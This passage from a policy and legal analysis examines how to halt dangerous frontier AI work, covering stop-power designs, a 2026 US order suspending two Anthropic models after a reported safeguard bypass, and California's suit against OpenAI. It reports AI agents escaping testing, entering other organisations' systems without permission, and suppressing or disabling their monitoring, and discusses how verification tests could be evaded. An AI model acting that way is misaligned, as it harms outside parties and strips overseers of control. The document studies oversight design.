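| | Evaluator has the final say | Private hold that lapses unless confirmed | Private finding that an agency must decide on |
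|---|---|---|---|
| **US delegation rules** | Unlawful under settled law | Disputed; fails on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning | Lawful under settled law if the agency can refuse |
| **US due process** | Probably unlawful without prompt, neutral review | Probably lawful with narrow triggers and quick review | Very probably lawful with quick review |
| **EU delegation rules** | Unlawful if she has wide discretion | Uncertain; best with objective triggers | Lawful if the agency makes its own decision |
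| **When the work stops** | At once | At once | When the agency acts |

Even the courts most favorable to private regulators would reject the first design. They upheld the horse-racing law because it gives the FTC final authority.

The second design protects the public best in the first few hours, but its legality is the hardest to predict. The stop ends if the agency does nothing, so a private decision never becomes permanent by default, and the developer's loss is limited and fairly small. A court that accepted the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would probably uphold the design if the agency could cancel the stop immediately. However, the developer would have to obey for up to three days before any official had agreed, which is very close to what the Fifth Circuit objected to.

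The third design is the most likely to survive a court challenge, but it works only as fast as the agency acts. The FRONTIER Act has much the same structure and gives the reviewer up to 72 hours just to refer an imminent danger. If the agency missed its legal deadline to decide, the reviewer would have to ask a judge to make it act, and the run would continue in the meantime. Congress could shorten the delay by funding a duty officer around the clock and requiring an answer within four hours.

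Congress could also enact the second design with the third as a fallback. Under the statute, if a court struck down the private hold, the reviewer's order would automatically become an urgent request to the duty officer. A developer that won its constitutional case would gain a few hours, and reviewers would still have a way to get dangerous work stopped.

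## Enforcing a stop: government orders, courts and checks on compliance

A developer that thinks a stop order is wrong has good reason to delay obeying it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic objected publicly but took them offline the same evening. The government was acting on a report from another company, not from an evaluator, but the episode is still the best evidence so far of how an outside finding can lead to a halt the developer doesn't want.

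### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

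On the evening of 11 June, a partner company told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN had identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic later confirmed this. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

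One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic remembered a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details, but the company left them up.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did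 not comply.

Anthropic could still lawfully serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic did not comply with the afternoon request, but it obeyed the letter within five hours. It mattered that the letter was an order, but Anthropic also had more reason than usual to avoid a fight with the government, because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier.

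Anthropic wrote that a single narrow way around a model's safeguards should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process, but did not think the order followed such a process. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said that fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order.

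The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

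According to DW, Anthropic undertook in return to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), reporting for Reuters, quote Lutnick's warning that the department could bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These commitments cover much more than the defect Amazon reported. They are also vague, and the department would decide whether Anthropic had kept them.

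### How the order measures up

The order can be compared with the eight things that a stop power should specify.

| Part of the power | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| **Holder** | The Commerce Secretary |
| **Activity covered** | Giving foreign nationals access to two named models |
| **Trigger** | Not stated |
| **Standard of proof** | Not stated |
| **Duration** | "Until further notice"; it lasted 18 days |
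| **Lifting condition** | None stated, though Anthropic could apply for licences |
| **Appeal** | Within the department, with the order normally still in force |
| **Sanction** | Criminal and civil penalties |

The missing trigger caused the most argument. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests that the government might have been applying. Under the first, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough, even if other models have it too. Anthropic relied on the first test, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including some much less capable than Fable 5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

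Hoefer thought there was a serious argument for the second test, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, so the test would let the government stop almost any release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models before release, but Hoefer pointed out that the government had published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

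The evidence was also unclear. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI did that kind of assessment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

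Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the legal authority and evidence for the order and the criteria for lifting it, and asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said none had to.

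Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act a month later.

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. A company can normally appeal an export control decision to the Commerce Department official who runs the bureau, in this case Kessler, but the decision stays in force unless he suspends it. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic could still have sued on constitutional grounds or argued that Lutnick had exceeded his legal authority, but it negotiated instead.

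Negotiation restored the models fairly quickly, though a short hold with a deadline might have been better. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, so a 72-hour hold would have expired around then. Officials would then have had to justify extending it.

The order may affect other developers' behaviour too. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for letting the government test models before release.

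But export controls are poorly suited to stopping dangerous work inside a company, because they restrict who can receive a technology. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls them a blunt tool. A similar order against OpenAI's July prototype would have barred foreign employees from accessing it, but American employees could have continued the tests that led to the attack.

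### California's suit against OpenAI

A government that lacks a suitable stop power can ask a court for an order. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office had opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the business it controls and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

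In California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It makes two legal claims:

- Under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
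- Under public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, the state alleges that unsafe training and testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the testing.

The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one incident the state describes, OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

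Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the violations and return money it obtained improperly, and he is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A halt at $5 million a day, the figure in the earlier example, would cost more than that in two hours. The penalties could be much larger if a judge counted violations differently, perhaps by the number of people OpenAI misled. Even so, an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

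OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The state, however, complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites the news site CyberScoop.

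No court had ruled on the claims by late November. The latest public development was a newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

OpenAI could argue that a court has nothing left to stop, because the attack ended in July and the company has since improved its safeguards. That argument is harder to make after the escape of 20 September and OpenAI's October disclosure, which the state cites, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and even disable monitoring.

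### What a judge could order

A final injunction comes only at the end of a case, which can take years. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint for creating a public nuisance, and other California cities and counties joined. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove the danger from homes. After an appeal narrowed that order, the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. California courts can therefore use nuisance law to make companies deal with a continuing danger, but a case that takes nineteen years would end too late to stop a training run.

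A judge can grant a preliminary injunction within weeks, and it takes effect while the case continues. A public authority has an advantage in getting one over an evaluator enforcing a private contract. Under a 1983 decision of the California Supreme Court, when a statute provides for injunctions and the authority is reasonably likely to win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm from the injunction. Bonta does not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction.

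The wording of an injunction can determine whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order to take some new action but not an order to refrain from something. If a judge ordered OpenAI to install better monitoring, OpenAI could probably delay complying until the appeal ended, whereas an order not to run agents without that monitoring would more likely remain in force.

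The injunction must also be specific. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the state wants an order ensuring that OpenAI develops and tests its models safely. A judge could not easily enforce an order in those words, because the two sides would disagree about what "safely" required. An order barring agents from running tools unless a named monitor is working would be much easier to enforce.

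### Court-appointed monitors

A judge can appoint someone to check whether a company is obeying an injunction. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, including appointing a receiver, who takes control of property or a business. Appointing a receiver would be extreme here. A monitor, who examines the company but does not run it, is more likely, particularly in a settlement.

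The closest precedent is probably the technical committee of three software experts that a federal court appointed in 2002, when it approved a settlement of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid them and gave them an office on its campus in Redmond. They could interview staff, inspect documents and read the Windows source code, subject to confidentiality rules.

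The committee could not give Microsoft orders. It reported violations to the government's lawyers, who could take Microsoft to court but could not use the committee's findings as evidence or call its members as witnesses. That rule made it easier for Microsoft's engineers to speak freely, but it also meant the government had to prove each violation with other evidence.

The settlement required Microsoft to give competitors the technical documents they needed to make their products work with Windows. The committee tested the documents and kept finding errors. Partly for that reason, the court extended its supervision, due to end in 2007, until 2011. The case gives some support for having outsiders test a repair, but a company barred from training models would find a four-year delay hard to accept.

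A settlement between California and OpenAI could give a similar committee more power. For example, OpenAI could agree that if the committee found a listed safeguard missing, the company would stop the affected work until the committee had tested a repair or the judge decided otherwise. The committee would then have stop-work authority backed by a court. Because OpenAI would have consented and a judge could overrule the committee, the constitutional objection to giving private reviewers public power would be much weaker. The state has not publicly proposed this.

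### Punishing disobedience

Someone who knowingly disobeys a court order can be held in contempt. In California, the side alleging contempt must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the order was valid and clear, and that the person knew about it, could have obeyed it and chose not to. A court order with the same wording as OpenAI's September announcement of a pause would have been a poor basis for contempt, because the announcement's phrase about tool use was ambiguous.

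California's fines for violating a court order are too small to make a frontier developer stop a training run. A judge can fine a person up to $1,000 for each act of contempt and jail them for up to five days. The Unfair Competition Law adds a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

Jail is a more serious threat. A judge can jail someone who refuses to follow an order they are still able to follow, and hold them until they comply. An executive who could shut down a run with one instruction would presumably give it within a day of being jailed. Few would let things get that far, because openly defying a court would also alarm investors and business partners.

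Federal judges can impose much larger fines for contempt and increase them daily until a company obeys. But even they can be slow to catch a company that pretends to comply. In 2021, a federal judge ordered Apple to let app makers tell customers about ways to pay outside its App Store. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on outside purchases. The judge did not find Apple in contempt until April 2025. An AI developer could similarly stop the run named in a judge's order but continue nearly the same work under another name.

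### How to tell whether work has stopped

Anyone who tried to use Fable 5 on the night of 12 June could see that it was unavailable. An internal training run has no outside users, so a reviewer needs other evidence that it has stopped.

The developer's logs are the most direct evidence of compliance. In a large data centre, scheduling software assigns work to the chips and records what ran, when, and which account started it. Embedded evaluators may be able to read some of these records. But the developer keeps them and could alter them, and an AI agent that can disable its monitoring might be able to alter them too. The records would be more reliable if the software continuously sent copies to a system that only the reviewer controlled. No developer is known to do this.

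Cloud providers keep their own records of chip use because they bill customers for it. These records could show that a developer's use fell sharply after a stop order, but not whether the remaining work was permitted. They also would not cover work on the developer's own machines. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The rule would not have covered American developers, and the Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

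Electricity use has the same limitation as cloud bills. A meter would show a drop in power if the chips used for a large run went idle, but the developer could give them other work within minutes. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a more precise method in which chips would save occasional records of a model's weights, and inspectors could later check these against the developer's account of its training. This could expose a hidden run after the fact, but it would need special software on the chips, and no government requires the method.

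A developer could require two people to approve moving or publishing a model's weights. In 2025, Anthropic introduced two-person approval for access to the weights of some models, to protect against theft. As far as is known, both people work for the company. If one were an outside reviewer, that reviewer could block a release by withholding approval, although a company that controlled the software could probably bypass the requirement.

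Inspectors can compare these records with what is happening on site. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access they would need to do this, but no reported right to inspect a halted run without notice. Even if a law such as Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act required the government to check, an inspector who arrived a week later would have to rely on logs for the days she had missed. Nuclear inspectors leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind for this reason, and a reviewer's own copy of the scheduling logs would serve much the same purpose.

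Staff can reveal what the records leave out, such as a manager's instruction to restart a halted run under a new name. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. California also protects other workers who report a suspected violation of law to the government. This would cover an engineer who reported that her company was defying a court order, but it might not cover her if the company was breaking only a private contract. A stop clause should therefore explicitly protect staff who report breaches of the contract.

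Legal protection may not be enough to overcome the fear that Mikita Balesni described among his former colleagues at OpenAI.

| Check | What exists now | What people have proposed or could add |
|---|---|---|
| **Access logs** | Developers' own records; some evaluators can read parts of them | Continuous copies under a reviewer's control |
| **Compute records** | Cloud providers' billing records | A duty to show them to a reviewer; records made by the chips |
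| **Two-party release** | Approval by two employees at Anthropic | One approval held by an outsider |
| **Inspection** | Access for embedded evaluators on agreed terms | Visits without notice; government checks after a stop order |
| **Staff reports** | Protection under SB 53 and general employment law | Explicit protection for reporting breaches of a stop contract |

A reviewer would need several of these checks together. If the scheduling logs showed that a run had ended at noon, the cloud provider's records showed a drop in computing use at the same time, and no employee contradicted them, she could be fairly confident that the run had stopped. If the two sets of records disagreed, she could start by investigating the discrepancy.

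### Testing a repair before work resumes

A reviewer must also check that the developer has fixed the problem that led to the stop. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's claim to have patched the holes they found. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and that CAISI tested the new safeguards. The fix took less than three weeks, which is encouraging, but it also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

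A repair can block the reported technique and still leave another route open, as OpenAI's did in early July. The reviewer should therefore design new tests herself and keep them secret until the developer says the repair is finished. Otherwise the developer might build a repair that works only on those tests, even without meaning to.

She also needs enough tests to tell whether the repair worked. In the earlier example, monitoring software missed 2 percent of agents' actions. If she plants 50 hidden actions, software that still misses 2 percent has about a 36 percent chance of catching them all (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). With 300 planted actions, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

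As a rough rule, if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one action in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 tests without a miss. Software can plant that many test actions quickly. But the calculation assumes that the planted actions resemble what agents do, and an agent that is trying to hide will look for kinds of action that the tests left out.

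She should also rerun the test that exposed the fault on both the old and the new version. If the old version now passes, the test no longer detects the fault, so a pass by the new version does not show that the repair works. Then she must check that the developer has installed the repair everywhere the order covers, because a monitor on one cluster of computers does not protect another.

The developer could then resume on a small scale, perhaps for a day with a few agents and no internet access, while the reviewer watches the logs. This would catch some faults that appear only in real use. But the July attack involved hundreds of agents working together, and a trial with ten agents might look safe.

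### When the work moves

A developer can comply with a stop order that names specific models and still continue the work with another model. The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept selling its other models. That was lawful and sensible, because nobody had suggested that the others needed to stop. But if an order named a model in training, the developer could copy the last checkpoint, rename the copy and resume training.

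A stop order should cover every copy of the model and any new model trained from its weights. If the fault lies in the monitoring or the sandbox, the order should cover all work that depends on them, whichever model is involved. This may halt a large part of the developer's research, so the order should allow the developer to exempt a project by showing that the project does not depend on the faulty safeguard.

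A developer can also move the work to another data centre. A court injunction usually binds people who know about it and help the defendant disobey, so a cloud provider that knowingly hosted the moved run could be in contempt. A reviewer might notice the move because a frontier model's weights are very large files. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave some of its systems to make stealing weights harder, and the same limit would also slow a developer moving its own weights secretly.

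An American developer that moved abroad might still be subject to US enforcement. A court with authority over a company can order it to stop work in other countries, and sending weights abroad may require an export licence. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to send Fable 5 to an overseas subsidiary.

A stop order is much harder to enforce against a foreign competitor. Isaac Harris, who heads the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and national security, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would treat Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous and had fewer safeguards. Anthropic said that models including Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. If Anthropic was right, anyone who wanted those results during the 18 days that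 Fable 5 was offline could have used Kimi instead.
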